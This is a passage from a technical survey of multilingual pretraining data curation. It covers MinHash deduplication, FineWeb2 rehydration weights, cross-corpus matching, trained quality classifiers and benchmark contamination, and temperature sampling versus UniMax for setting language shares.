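$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}.$$

Lee and colleagues used the same kind of rule with 450 buckets of 20, which takes 9,000 numbers per document.

| Overlap s | Chance of a match with 14 buckets of 8 | Chance of a match with 450 buckets of 20 |
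|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Both versions are designed to catch documents that overlap by about three quarters. The larger signature separates duplicates from non-duplicates much more sharply, but it needs about 80 times as many hashes. With the smaller signature, a fair number of documents that are only half alike will end up in the same cluster.

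A few small edits can bring the overlap between two nearly identical documents below 0.75. If someone changes ten scattered words in a 300-word news report, each change alters five of the 296 5-grams, so the two versions share 246 of 346 distinct 5-grams. Their overlap is 0.71, and the rule matches them only about 61% of the time.

The first step requires a program that can find where words end. If it looked for spaces in Thai or Chinese, it would treat a whole phrase or sentence as one word. A single edited character could then change a 5-gram that covers most of a paragraph, and near-copies would go undetected. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues used the same word-splitting programs as for their filters. Using a related language's program is probably less risky here than in filtering, because a wrong split does little harm as long as the program splits both copies in the same way.

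Another option is to use runs of five characters, which needs no word splitter. But unrelated documents in the same language share many short letter sequences, so it makes sense to check the estimated overlap again before deleting anything.

### Within each snapshot or across all of them

FineWeb draws on 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken over about ten years. Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicates across all of them would give the best corpus. They worked backwards from the newest snapshot, deleting from each older one whatever had already appeared. This reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. But models trained on 350 billion tokens of the result were barely better than models trained on the data with all its duplicates, and far behind models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier English corpus.

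To find out why, FineWeb examined one snapshot from 2013. Global deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. FineWeb deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on those tokens and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text was better. Samples of the kept text had more advertising, keyword lists and broken formatting.

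A good page tends to stay online for years, so it appears in many snapshots, and global deduplication deletes it from all but the newest. Spam pages often vanish quickly or change with every visit, so they look unique. The text left in an old snapshot is therefore mostly text that appeared nowhere else.

So the FineWeb team deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them matched RefinedWeb. Several milder forms of global deduplication did no better. The team hypothesizes that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

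The experiment on the 2013 snapshot is convincing for that snapshot, but the problem is smaller for the corpus as a whole. Global deduplication keeps one copy of each good page in a newer snapshot, but it reduces the weight of pages that had many copies. A page that was in 50 snapshots goes from 50 copies to one, while a spam page that had one copy still has one.

The evidence for deduplicating each snapshot separately is also limited, because the test models trained on only 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, or less than 2%. Even a page with a copy in all 96 snapshots would appear fewer than two times on average in that sample. Training on the whole corpus would include all 96 copies, which makes the memorisation that Lee and colleagues worried about likely. The short runs show that pages persisting across snapshots are good text, but they can't show how many copies a long run should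 include.

### FineWeb2's repetition weights

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues went back to global deduplication, separately for each language and with the same MinHash settings. This time they recorded how many documents had been in each cluster, which let them decide how often to repeat a page, a step they call rehydration.

FineWeb2 first trained models on documents from different ranges of cluster size, to see which sizes held the best text. Doing this for every language would take far too much compute, so it used its rule-based filters as a guide instead, measuring the share of documents they remove at each cluster size. In French and most of the other languages checked, the result is a U-shaped curve. The filters remove many of the documents that had no duplicates and many of those with an extreme number, but fewer of those in between. This pattern closely matched the results of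 the training runs.

The weights follow from the curve. Documents from the cluster size with the lowest removal rate appear ten times in the training data. Documents from any cluster size with a removal rate above the overall average appear once. The rest get a weight in between. If r is the removal rate for a given cluster size, R the overall rate and r_min the lowest rate, a straight line between the two endpoints gives

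$$w = 1 + 9\cdot\frac{R - r}{R - r_{\min}} \quad \text{for } r < R.$$

In a made-up example, the filters remove 50% of all documents but only 30% of those at the best cluster size. A cluster size with a 40% removal rate would then get a weight of 5.5, which a developer would round.

Tang and colleagues (2024), who built the English corpus TxT360, had already tried something similar with weights chosen by hand. They repeated documents 3 times if they had 2 to 5 duplicates, 5 times for 6 to 100, 8 times for 101 to 1,000, and 10 times for more than 1,000. Penedo and colleagues object that these weights favour the most duplicated documents, which are often poor, judging by their own curves. Fixed ranges also don't work equally well across languages, because all clusters are smaller in a smaller corpus. A Swahili page with five copies might be as widespread, relative to its corpus, as a French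 page with a hundred.

Both objections seem right. The weakness of the FineWeb2 method is that it relies on filters that check only surface features. It also assumes that when the filters reject many documents of a given cluster size, the documents that pass are worse too.

Penedo and colleagues trained models on 350 billion tokens from before and after deduplication. Deduplication generally raised scores, but the gain varied greatly between languages, with no visible link to how much text a language has. A weak link would be hard to see with so few test languages. Languages that gained little or nothing from deduplication still gained from rehydration. This fits the explanation from the English experiments that removing copies reduces the spam a model sees but also gives good pages less weight, with the balance differing between languages.

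FineWeb and FineWeb2 deduplicate differently, but both give extra weight to pages that the crawler found more than once. FineWeb deduplicates within snapshots, which keeps one copy of a page for every snapshot it was in, up to 96. FineWeb2's rehydration sets the number of copies deliberately, up to ten, and only this method can hold back spam that the crawler found a hundred thousand times. These weights multiply with epochs. If a model trains on a small language's corpus for four epochs, it sees a document with a weight of ten 40 times, and repeating a small corpus too often does harm.

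### What other developers do

Recent projects have mostly moved towards global deduplication, at least where they have enough computing power. HPLT's second version removed duplicates within each crawl. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) switched to global deduplication for every language except English, Russian and Chinese, which were excluded because of the computation required, not quality. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), a corpus of 24 trillion tokens, compromised by removing exact copies across all 101 snapshots but near-copies only within each one. Computation may be less of an obstacle than it was. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a global MinHash pass over tens of billions of documents for a small Chinese-English model.

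In *TUCANO 2 COOL*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) chose how to deduplicate Portuguese data according to its source. They pooled many existing datasets, which mostly come from the same crawls, and deduplicated them globally. They deduplicated newly processed snapshots, which are recent and overlap less, within each snapshot.

Global deduplication can remove most of a corpus. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe the data for a family of French-English models. For English, they used the web part of TxT360, which global near-deduplication had already cut by 80%, to 4.83 trillion tokens. For French, they deduplicated 3.5 trillion tokens of filtered text themselves. To save memory, they first deduplicated it in ten separate parts, which left 2 trillion tokens, and then all together, which left 822 billion, less than a quarter of the filtered text.

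That figure is striking because they defined duplicates strictly, using runs of 13 words instead of five. With 13-word runs, the news report with ten changed words would have an overlap of only 0.38 with the original, and the rule would almost never match the two. They also added French weekdays and months to their software's list of patterns, presumably so that copies with different dates would still match. Other languages would need their own lists.

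Godey and colleagues then repeated documents in the English part using FineWeb2's weights. This is a questionable shortcut, because the FineWeb2 method is meant to derive weights from the corpus they are applied to. FineWeb2 contains no English, so these weights must come from another language.

### MixMinMatch: agreement between corpora

Several teams have built corpora from the same web, so the corpora overlap. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, pooled seven Arabic corpora and found that 41% of the tokens were duplicates. They propose using this overlap as a sign of quality, because a page that several teams kept after applying different filters is more likely to be good than a page that only one team kept.

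MixMinMatch has three steps. The first is to pool the existing corpora, record where each document came from, and apply filters suited to each language. The second is to run MinHash over the whole pool, using 14 buckets of 8 hashes and runs of five characters, and accept a match only if the estimated overlap is at least 0.8. The third is to keep one document from each cluster that contains documents from at least two corpora. This last step takes almost no extra compute, since anyone who pools corpora has to deduplicate them anyway. By comparison, MixMinMatch estimates that scoring 300 billion tokens with even an efficient quality classifier would take about 8,000 GPU-hours.

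MixMinMatch tested the method in Arabic, Hindi and Turkish with FineWeb2's setup of small single-language models, each trained on 29 billion tokens. Scores again run from 0 (guessing) to 100.

| Language | Best single corpus | Pooled and deduplicated | Found in at least two corpora | Found in at least two corpora other than the best one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 15.4 (ArabicWeb24) | 15.3 | 16.1 | 15.2 |
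| Hindi | 8.0 (CulturaX) | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Turkish | 19.4 (FineWeb2) | 20.3 | 20.4 | 20.3 |

The matched text beat the best single corpus in all three languages. Comparing it with the pooled text is fairer, since this isolates the effect of agreement. Compared with pooling, matching helped in Arabic, made practically no difference in Turkish, and was slightly worse in Hindi. In Hindi and Turkish, most of the gain over the best single corpus seems to come from combining corpora.

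The last column is better evidence that agreement between corpora helps. Alrashed and Orabona tested whether the matched text was good only because it included text from the best corpus by requiring each document to appear in two other corpora. The scores hardly changed in Hindi and Turkish. When they instead removed from the pooled text whatever only the best corpus contained, the score fell to 14.4 in Arabic and 19.1 in Turkish, below the scores for the matched text. But these differences are about one point, and Turkish scores varied by more than that in FineWeb2's threshold experiments, probably partly by chance.

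The idea also depends on the corpora being independent, which they are not. CulturaX is partly built from mC4, the multilingual version of C4, so a page found in both has passed an extra round of cleaning but has not been independently selected twice. Nearly all the corpora draw on Common Crawl, and a page that stayed online for years had more chances to enter several of them. Agreement between corpora may therefore partly reflect how long a page stayed online, which the FineWeb experiments had already linked to quality.

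A page that only one corpus contains can still be excellent. ArabicWeb24 is the best single Arabic corpus, yet 94% of its documents survived deduplication against the other six, which means the other corpora mostly lacked them. Alrashed and Orabona acknowledge this and suggest giving more weight to a page's inclusion in a better corpus.

MixMinMatch takes little enough compute to be worth trying for languages with plenty of text. It is much less suitable for languages with little text, because the matched sets contain only about a fifth of the filtered tokens and these languages can rarely do without the rest. If several corpora use similar language identifiers, they may also contain the same mislabelled pages, which matching would then keep.

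### Duplicates by meaning

MinHash compares wording, so it misses articles that report the same facts in different words. SemDeDup is a method for finding these. A small model converts each document into a vector representing its meaning, and a program groups similar vectors into clusters and deletes documents that are too close to another in the same cluster. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) applied this after MinHash to a collection of texts about manufacturing, and the two steps together removed about 80% of the documents. The collection covers one specialised field, so this result is weak evidence about general web text in many languages.

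Multilingual corpora raise the harder question of whether a translation counts as a duplicate. The closest evidence comes from Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. They machine-translated 1,000 English web texts into Chinese, French and German. For each text they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would shift the model's parameters. They compared the gradients of each original and its translation, using pairs of unrelated English texts as a baseline.

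In small models, a translation's gradient was often no closer to the original's than that of an unrelated English text, because the language mattered more than the content. In more capable models, translations were consistently closer. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that translations act increasingly like exact duplicates as models improve. They express this as an effective number of documents,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K},$$

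where n is the number of documents in training, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ measures how similar the training signals are when two documents share a meaning. With 10 million documents and 1 million meanings, a ρ of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of 5 million independent documents, and a ρ of 0.5 leaves only 1.7 million.

They also trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on limited pools of documents. Repetition did little harm to the small models, but the harm grew quickly with model size. A developer who tests a repetitive corpus on small models could therefore underestimate the harm to a large one. These experiments used exact repeats of English text, because the models were too small to detect when different texts share a meaning, so they don't show that translations do the same damage.

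Two texts can also be closer to each other than to an unrelated text without being duplicates. A Telugu translation of an English article may add few new facts, but the model can still learn Telugu from it, which it cannot do from the original. Deleting the translation would shorten training slightly but leave less text in a language that already has little. The models that produce the vectors are probably also least reliable in such languages, so they could easily make two different Telugu documents look like duplicates.

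## Filtering with trained quality classifiers: FineWeb2-HQ, JQL and MuRating

Developers train quality classifiers to pick out texts that explain something well. Rule-based filters and deduplication don't measure this, so a well-formatted advertisement passes both as easily as a good article on photosynthesis.

A strong language model or a group of people scores a sample of documents, and a much smaller model is trained to predict these scores from the text. The small model then scores the whole corpus, and the developer keeps the best-scoring part. Developers use a small model for this step because scoring billions of pages with a large one would cost too much.

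Some developers skip the scoring. They give the classifier a pile of text they consider good and a pile of random web pages, and train it to tell the two apart. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives a document x the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two probabilities describe how common such a document is in each pile. A document that is nine times as common in the good pile as on the web scores 0.9, even if it is rare in both. A document that is typical of the good pile scores only 0.5 if the web has just as much like it. So the classifier looks for whatever sets the good pile apart from ordinary web pages.

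Both versions became popular through English corpora. For FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, the language model Llama 3 graded about 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports that the 38 billion tokens that passed the resulting filter trained a model about as well as 350 billion unfiltered tokens. DCLM, another English corpus, used two piles, and the good pile held machine-written answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, like FineWeb-Edu, used language models as judges.

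### A classifier for each language

Messmer and colleagues built FineWeb2-HQ by applying DCLM's approach to 20 languages. They trained a separate classifier for each language so that the patterns of one would not affect the filtering of another. The examples of good text came from five multilingual collections. Two contain exam questions, including professional translations of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The other three contain instructions with answers, or conversations with an assistant. Each classifier was trained on up to 80,000 of these examples and an equal number of random FineWeb2 documents.

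XLM-RoBERTa, an existing multilingual model, turns the first 512 tokens of each document into a vector of 768 numbers. A small neural network then converts the vector into a quality score. Computing the vectors for all 20 languages took about 4,000 GPU-hours. Training a classifier on them then took minutes on a CPU.

The choice of text used as examples of good quality mattered a lot. Messmer and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of the five collections and compared language models trained on the text each classifier selected. The largest collection, which is machine-generated and has no guarantee of quality, gave better results than any other single collection. The collection of regional exam questions gave worse results than using no classifier. Its German part consists mostly of driving test questions, so the classifier presumably learned to favor text about traffic rules.

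### One scorer for many languages

Training a separate classifier for each language requires good examples in each one, and many languages have few. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with JQL (pronounced "jackal"), which uses the same small scorer for every language.

JQL started with 511 English documents that FineWeb-Edu's judge had already graded. Three people regraded each one on the same scale from 0 to 5, and a majority agreed on 78.5% of them. The team then machine-translated the documents into 35 European languages and used them to test language models as judges. The three best, from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, graded about 14 million web documents in those languages.

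Ali and colleagues built the scorer on an embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with the same meaning in different languages. They left the model unchanged and trained a small scoring network, called a head, on top of it for each judge. This setup scores about 11,000 documents a minute on one GPU, so scoring FineWeb2's 360 million French documents would take about 23 days.

The judges ranked documents in much the same order, but Gemma gave the highest grades, followed by Mistral and then Llama. A fixed cutoff such as 3 would therefore keep very different amounts of text depending on the judge, so Ali and colleagues used percentiles instead. Their stricter setting kept a document only if each of the three heads scored it in its top 30%, and the milder setting used the top 40%.

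The heads also worked on Arabic, Thai and Chinese, which were not in their training data. They did noticeably worse on Irish, Maltese and Basque, although those languages were in the data, probably because the embedding model had seen little of them. The accuracy figures may overstate how well the heads score web pages written in Maltese or Basque, because the test documents were translated from English and tend to be cleaner than real web pages.

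### From comparisons to scores

English already has several good quality raters, but they use different scales and favor different documents. *MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) merges four of them by recording only which of two documents each one rates higher. The four are the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, a prompted model called AskLLM, and GPT-4o. Together they compared 300,000 pairs of English documents.

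The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking chess players and sports teams, turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that the chance of document A beating document B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Suppose A is an article on photosynthesis, B is a local news report and C is a product page. Three of the four raters prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, and all four prefer A to C. Based on the first two results alone, the gap between scores would be ln 3 = 1.10 for each pair, which gives a probability of 0.75. A would then beat C with probability 0.90, but all four raters preferred A, so the best fit has slightly wider gaps. With C set at 0, B scores 1.42 and A scores 2.84. These scores are a compromise between the three results, giving a probability of 0.81 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.94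 for A over C. Adding the same number to all three scores would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

MuRating scores documents with a neural network that reads the text, so it can also score documents that have not been compared with others. To provide training data for 17 more languages, GPT-4o translated pairs of English documents, and each translated pair kept the verdict given to the originals. Some pairs were in a single language, and others combined two languages. A third group consisted of texts paired with their own translations, with a target probability of 0.5, to teach the network that language alone should not affect the score.

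Pairwise comparisons of documents stay more consistent across translations than individual grades do. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same texts in English, Arabic and Spanish. Its grades for middling documents, on a scale from 1 to 10, shifted considerably between languages, but its preferences between two documents hardly changed. The test used only 200 pairs per language and covered only languages that GPT-4o translates well.

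### How much the models gained

All three teams compared their selections with text that had already passed rule-based filters, so the gains are improvements over rule-based filtering. JQL replaces the rules, while the other two methods add to them.

| Method | Languages | Share kept in the tests | Model size | Result without and with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2-HQ | 20, of which 5 tested | 10% of documents; 56% for Arabic, 65% for Danish | 1 billion | 33.3 and 34.5 (average of nine French tests) |
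| JQL, stricter | 35, of which 13 tested | 16% fewer tokens than the rules keep | 2 billion | 7.2% higher |
| JQL, milder | as above | 5% more tokens than the rules keep | 2 billion | 4.6% higher |
| MuRating | 17 and English | 10% of tokens | 1.2 billion | 48.7 and 51.0 (average of 11 groups of tests) |

We can't tell from the last column which method is best, because the tests and measures differ. JQL's percentages are relative changes in the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. An increase of 7.2% would raise that probability from 0.30 to about 0.32.

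The French gain is small enough that chance could explain much of it. Messmer and colleagues also trained models after removing every document that shared a run of 13 words with the tests. This removed only 0.14% of the unfiltered French documents, yet the unfiltered model's average score rose from 33.3 to 34.1. Removing leaked questions should not improve a model's scores, so most of that rise is probably noise. The filtered model's lead shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6.

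Other results indicate that the effect is probably real. In English, the same classifier produced a gain of 2.9 points, or 2.3 after the removal. In a second comparison, unfiltered text had a worse average rank across Chinese, German and French than all 12 combinations of classifier and threshold. In each of these three languages, a model trained on the best filtered text needed only about 20 billion tokens to match the level that the model trained on unfiltered text reached after 119 billion.

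MuRating's gain is more impressive than it looks, because the unfiltered model it was compared with trained on 50% more text. MuRating also beat FineWeb2-HQ by 51.8 to 49.0 in a comparison over 13 languages. However, most of the tests are translations of English ones, which may favour a standard of quality learned from English. Chen and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which beat one that used a different quality rater by 57.2 to 56.2. They did not compare it with an unfiltered model, so whether the gain over unfiltered text holds at that size remains open.

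Messmer and colleagues also report that filtering eased the curse of multilinguality. A model trained on filtered text in all five languages did slightly better in French than a French-only model that had seen the same amount of French. With unfiltered text, the multilingual model did slightly worse. The pattern held in every language except Chinese, though the French results come from single runs.

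### Educational text in Portuguese

A team that works on one language can build its whole filtering pipeline for that language. For the Tucano 2 models, Corrêa and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B grade 700,000 Portuguese documents for educational value, then trained several Portuguese language models to predict its grades. The best one had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.57 when predicting the exact grade over five classes. Its score rose to 0.79 when separating grades of 3 and above from the rest, which is all that filtering requires.

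It classified 119 billion of the corpus's 318 billion tokens as educational. Corrêa and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 46 billion tokens each. The model trained on educational text scored 32.8% on a Portuguese version of ARC Challenge, a school science test with mostly four-choice questions. The one trained on the remaining text scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give.

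This comparison is between the better and worse parts of the corpus, so it exaggerates what a developer would gain by filtering. Curió-Edu, a separate Portuguese project that Corrêa and colleagues describe, provides a fairer comparison. Its 7-billion-parameter model continued training on only educational and scientific text. It used a tenth of the data and a fifth of the compute of a version that continued training on the full corpus, and performed better.

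### Do classifiers select what the tests ask for?

Most of these gains are on benchmarks, and many benchmarks consist of exam questions. A classifier that selects textbook-like pages could raise a model's scores without making it better at much else.

In the English comparison by Messmer and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu's filter improved the model's results on school subjects but slightly lowered them on everyday knowledge. The score on ARC Challenge rose from 30.1% to 38.5% and on MMLU from 30.3% to 34.7%. The score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict how an everyday scene or set of instructions continues, fell from 59.3% to 57.0%, and the score on a test of practical knowledge about physical objects fell from 76.2% to 74.1%.

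Nait Saada and colleagues found a related pattern in models with 350 million parameters. As they kept a smaller share of web text, scores on an easy science test generally rose. For most collections, the models also got better at predicting the good text that the classifier had learned from, but only up to a point, after which they got worse. With two of the collections, strict filtering made them worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text.

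This follows from the formula for the score, which makes the classifier favour the part of the good pile that least resembles the web and neglect the rest. The favoured part is also the closest to the benchmarks. Nait Saada and colleagues see this as useful, since the part that resembles the web probably contains more noise. Even so, a high score mainly means that a page differs from ordinary web text in a direction set by the choice of good examples.

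Godey and colleagues tried to avoid this bias in Gaperon, their French-English models. They asked Llama 3.1 to label documents as low, medium or high quality based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general reader, but not educational value. They then trained a small classifier on the labels for 500,000 documents, half of them French.

The finished models generated good text but did poorly on benchmarks. Another Llama model, used as a judge, rated the 8-billion-parameter model's French continuations of news and book summaries above those of similar models. But the 8-billion-parameter model averaged only 68.1 on English benchmarks and 65.7 on French ones, while EuroLLM, which is slightly larger and was trained on as many tokens, scored 74.0 and 71.8.

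Godey and colleagues take this as evidence that selecting for linguistic quality improves fluency but lowers benchmark scores. There are good reasons to doubt that the filter is the main cause of the lower scores. In their own early tests, small models trained on the top 10% of their English text did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on FineWeb-Edu, and the final training mix contained both datasets. They also list other possible causes, including lower numerical precision and the way they packed documents together. They think these played no major role, but they lacked the compute to test them separately. A Llama model chose the training text and another Llama model judged the fluency of the output, so the improvement in fluency may partly reflect preferences the two models share.

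### Leaked test questions

A classifier can also raise benchmark scores by selecting leaked copies of the test, because a page with a question, four options and a worked answer looks very educational.

To measure this, Godey and colleagues mixed 35 questions from three benchmarks into 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked them all with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier placed every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high, while Gaperon's did not clearly rank them above the other documents. If all the leaked questions are in the top 5% of a corpus and a developer keeps only that 5%, the questions' share of the training data rises 20-fold.

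Chen and colleagues criticise FineWeb2-HQ for using benchmark questions as examples of good text, because this risks contamination. The criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to MuRating, because two of MuRating's four raters are the classifiers that ranked leaked questions highest.

How much this matters depends on how many leaked questions there are to begin with. Godey and colleagues estimate that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers used DCLM's text, compared with 1% for its predecessor. Some of these matches aren't evidence of a leak, since a phrase like "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear anywhere. OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but the gap was also 6.2 points for an early version of Gaperon and 6.4 for EuroLLM, so the matched questions may just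 be easier.

Other audits have found less contamination. Messmer and colleagues looked for 13-word overlaps with the tests and flagged 0.16% of English documents before filtering and 0.19% after. In French the share was 0.14% before and after. That is far from a twentyfold increase, but many of the flagged documents probably shared only a common passage with a test, which would hide a rise in real leaks. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that on nine of twelve tests, fewer than 0.3% of questions overlapped with the training text. MMLU was among the three exceptions, all of which overlapped most with FineWeb-Edu. On inspection, the overlaps came from encyclopedic passages and did not reveal the answers.

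Godey and colleagues also deliberately trained a version of Gaperon on the test questions. The model reached the level of Qwen2, a strong model of similar size, only once test data made up 16% of the mix in the last stage of training. A few stray copies are therefore unlikely to explain a large lead, although copies that a model sees early in training may have more effect. Test data still leaks into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public base models, when shown a few test questions, wrote out others with their answers, but its results don't show that quality filters caused the leaks.

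The evidence for a bias towards exam-like text is stronger than the evidence that leaked questions inflate the scores. Developers can reduce both problems by removing known test questions before training and by evaluating the finished model on tasks that don't resemble exams.

### What strict filtering costs a small language

Filtering with a quality classifier can remove almost all of a corpus. *DAiSy* (2026) applied a multilingual version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier to FineWeb2's text in French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. Only 1.56% of documents scored 3 or higher, and keeping only those reduced the text from 2.27 trillion tokens to 39 billion.

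In the Tucano 2 corpus, 37% of tokens reached the same nominal grade. Part of the difference is that Corrêa and colleagues pooled many datasets that others had already cleaned. The rest probably comes from differences between the classifiers, which supports Ali and colleagues' argument that a fixed grade means little unless you know which classifier assigned it.

Losing 90% of the text is affordable in French but not in a language with little to start with. If a corpus has D tokens, the filter keeps a fraction k of them, and the training plan calls for T tokens in that language, then

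$$\text{epochs} = \frac{T}{kD}.$$

If a language has 5 billion tokens of text and a planned share of 30 billion training tokens, the model passes over the unfiltered text 6 times. If a classifier keeps only the best 10%, the model passes over the remaining half a billion tokens 60 times. Filtering then helps only if the benefit of better text outweighs the harm of the extra repetition.

Messmer and colleagues avoided most of this by filtering less. They kept 56% of the Arabic data and 65% of the Danish data so that about 70 billion tokens remained, and the gains in those two languages were smaller. They stopped at 20 languages because the number of documents falls quickly beyond that.

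JQL's milder setting is the most promising option for smaller languages. It replaces the rules instead of adding a second filter after them, and it kept slightly more text than the rules while still producing better models. However, a percentile threshold always keeps about the same share of documents, even when most are worthless or in the wrong language. For a corpus like FineWeb2's Moroccan Arabic, where only about 4% of the sampled documents were genuine, a developer would have to fix the language labels first.

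Another option is to delete only the worst documents and use the scores to decide how often to repeat the rest. Godey and colleagues partly did this, using their scores to weight documents as well as remove them. For most small languages, there is no direct evidence about which approach works best. Penedo and colleagues note that many of FineWeb2's datasets are too small even for the short training runs they used to compare filters.

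## Setting language shares: temperature sampling in mT5 and the UniMax rule

After cleaning the text, a developer has to divide a fixed number of training tokens among the languages. If each language gets its natural share, meaning its share of the available text, languages with little text make up almost none of the training data. Giving every language an equal share may mean repeating the few documents in those languages hundreds of times. The usual rules set shares between these two extremes.

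### Temperature sampling

For years the standard rule was temperature sampling. If p is a language's natural share, its share of training is

$$q_l = \frac{p_l^{1/T}}{\sum_{l'} p_{l'}^{1/T}},$$

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the shares stay natural, and as T rises they move towards equality. Google's early multilingual model mBERT used 1.43, and the later XLM-R and mT5 used 3.33. Newer models have long since replaced all three, but their temperatures are still in use. Some papers state the exponent 1/T instead, so 3.33 appears as 0.3.

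Suppose three languages have 1,000 billion, 100 billion and 1 billion tokens of text, and the training budget is 300 billion tokens. At T = 3.33, temperature sampling reduces the ratio between them from 1,000 to 100 to 1 to about 8 to 4 to 1.

| Text available (billion tokens) | Training tokens at T = 1 (billion) | At T = 1.43 | At T = 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 272 | 248 | 184 |
| 100 | 27 | 50 | 92 |
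| 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 23 |

At 3.33 the model reads the smallest language's text about 23 times, and never sees four fifths of the largest language's text.

The developer sets the 23 epochs only indirectly, through the temperature and the token budget. The number of epochs is proportional to n^(1/T − 1), where n is the amount of text in the language, so at this temperature a language with a thousandth as much text as another goes through about 126 times as many epochs. The number also grows with the budget. With 3,000 billion training tokens and the same temperature, the model would train on the smallest language's text about 230 times.

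Real corpora are more lopsided than this example. In mC4, the corpus behind mT5, English has 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. Chung and colleagues calculate that training at mT5's temperature for a trillion tokens repeats the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times. A lower temperature would reduce the repetition but give English more of the budget, and there may be no temperature that suits both the largest and the smallest languages.

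### How UniMax works

UniMax, the rule that Chung and colleagues propose, treats these as two separate problems. The developer sets a maximum number of epochs N, and the rule makes the shares as equal as that limit allows:

1. Sort the languages from least text to most.
2. Take the next language and divide the remaining budget equally among it and all the languages after it.
3. If this equal part is more than N epochs of the language's text, give the language exactly N epochs. Otherwise give it the equal part.
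4. Subtract what the language received from the budget and return to step 2.

For the same three languages with a cap of four epochs, an equal share of the 300 billion tokens is 100 billion. That would be 100 epochs of the smallest language, so it gets only four epochs, or 4 billion tokens. This leaves 296 billion, or 148 billion for each of the other two languages. The middle language has 100 billion tokens, so its share is about one and a half epochs, which is under the cap. The largest language gets the other 148 billion.

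UniMax does not always produce nearly equal shares. With a budget of 3,000 billion, the middle language also reaches its cap, and the three languages get 2,596, 400 and 4 billion. If the budget is large enough for every language to reach its cap, the shares equal the natural ones. The shares are therefore most equal when the budget is small compared with the available text.

The rule also makes the shares of languages with large corpora less sensitive to errors in building the corpus. Chung and colleagues found that mC4's lists of bad words had removed a lot of harmless Chinese and Japanese text, because the banned strings also occurred inside ordinary words. Fixing the lists more than doubled the Chinese text. Under mT5's temperature, this correction alone would raise the amount of Chinese in training by about a fifth relative to other languages. Under UniMax it would change nothing unless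 Chinese were at its cap, because only a capped language's allowance rises and falls with the size of its corpus, including any mislabelled pages.

Both rules need a measure of how much text a language has. UniMax counts characters because counting tokens requires a tokenizer, and training a tokenizer also requires choosing language shares. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses words. No unit treats all languages equally. For example, a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter, so equal character counts favour Chinese.

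### The evidence for UniMax

Chung and colleagues compared UniMax with sampling at temperatures of 1 and 3.33 in models of 1.2, 3.7 and 13 billion parameters. They used an eighth of mT5's training budget and capped UniMax at one epoch, so it repeated no text.

At a temperature of 3.33, the largest model clearly overfitted on Yoruba. Its loss on unseen Yoruba text began to rise as it memorised the training text. The 3.7-billion-parameter model overfitted slightly and the smallest not at all. When trained four times as long, the smallest model also overfitted, after about 300,000 steps. Earlier tests of temperature had used models of at most a billion parameters, or shorter runs, so overfitting could easily have gone unnoticed.

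The main downstream test was TyDi QA, in which a model answers questions that native speakers of nine languages wrote from scratch. This avoids the faults of translated tests.

| Model size (parameters) | T = 1 | T = 3.33 | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 80.1 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| 3.7 billion | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| 13 billion | 82.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

UniMax won at every size, but its lead over a temperature of 3.33 fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 as models grew. If overfitting in large models were the main problem, we'd expect the lead to grow. The 0.4-point lead may also be noise. In the smallest model, caps of 1, 5 and 10 epochs scored 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8, and there is no obvious reason for the middle cap to do worst.

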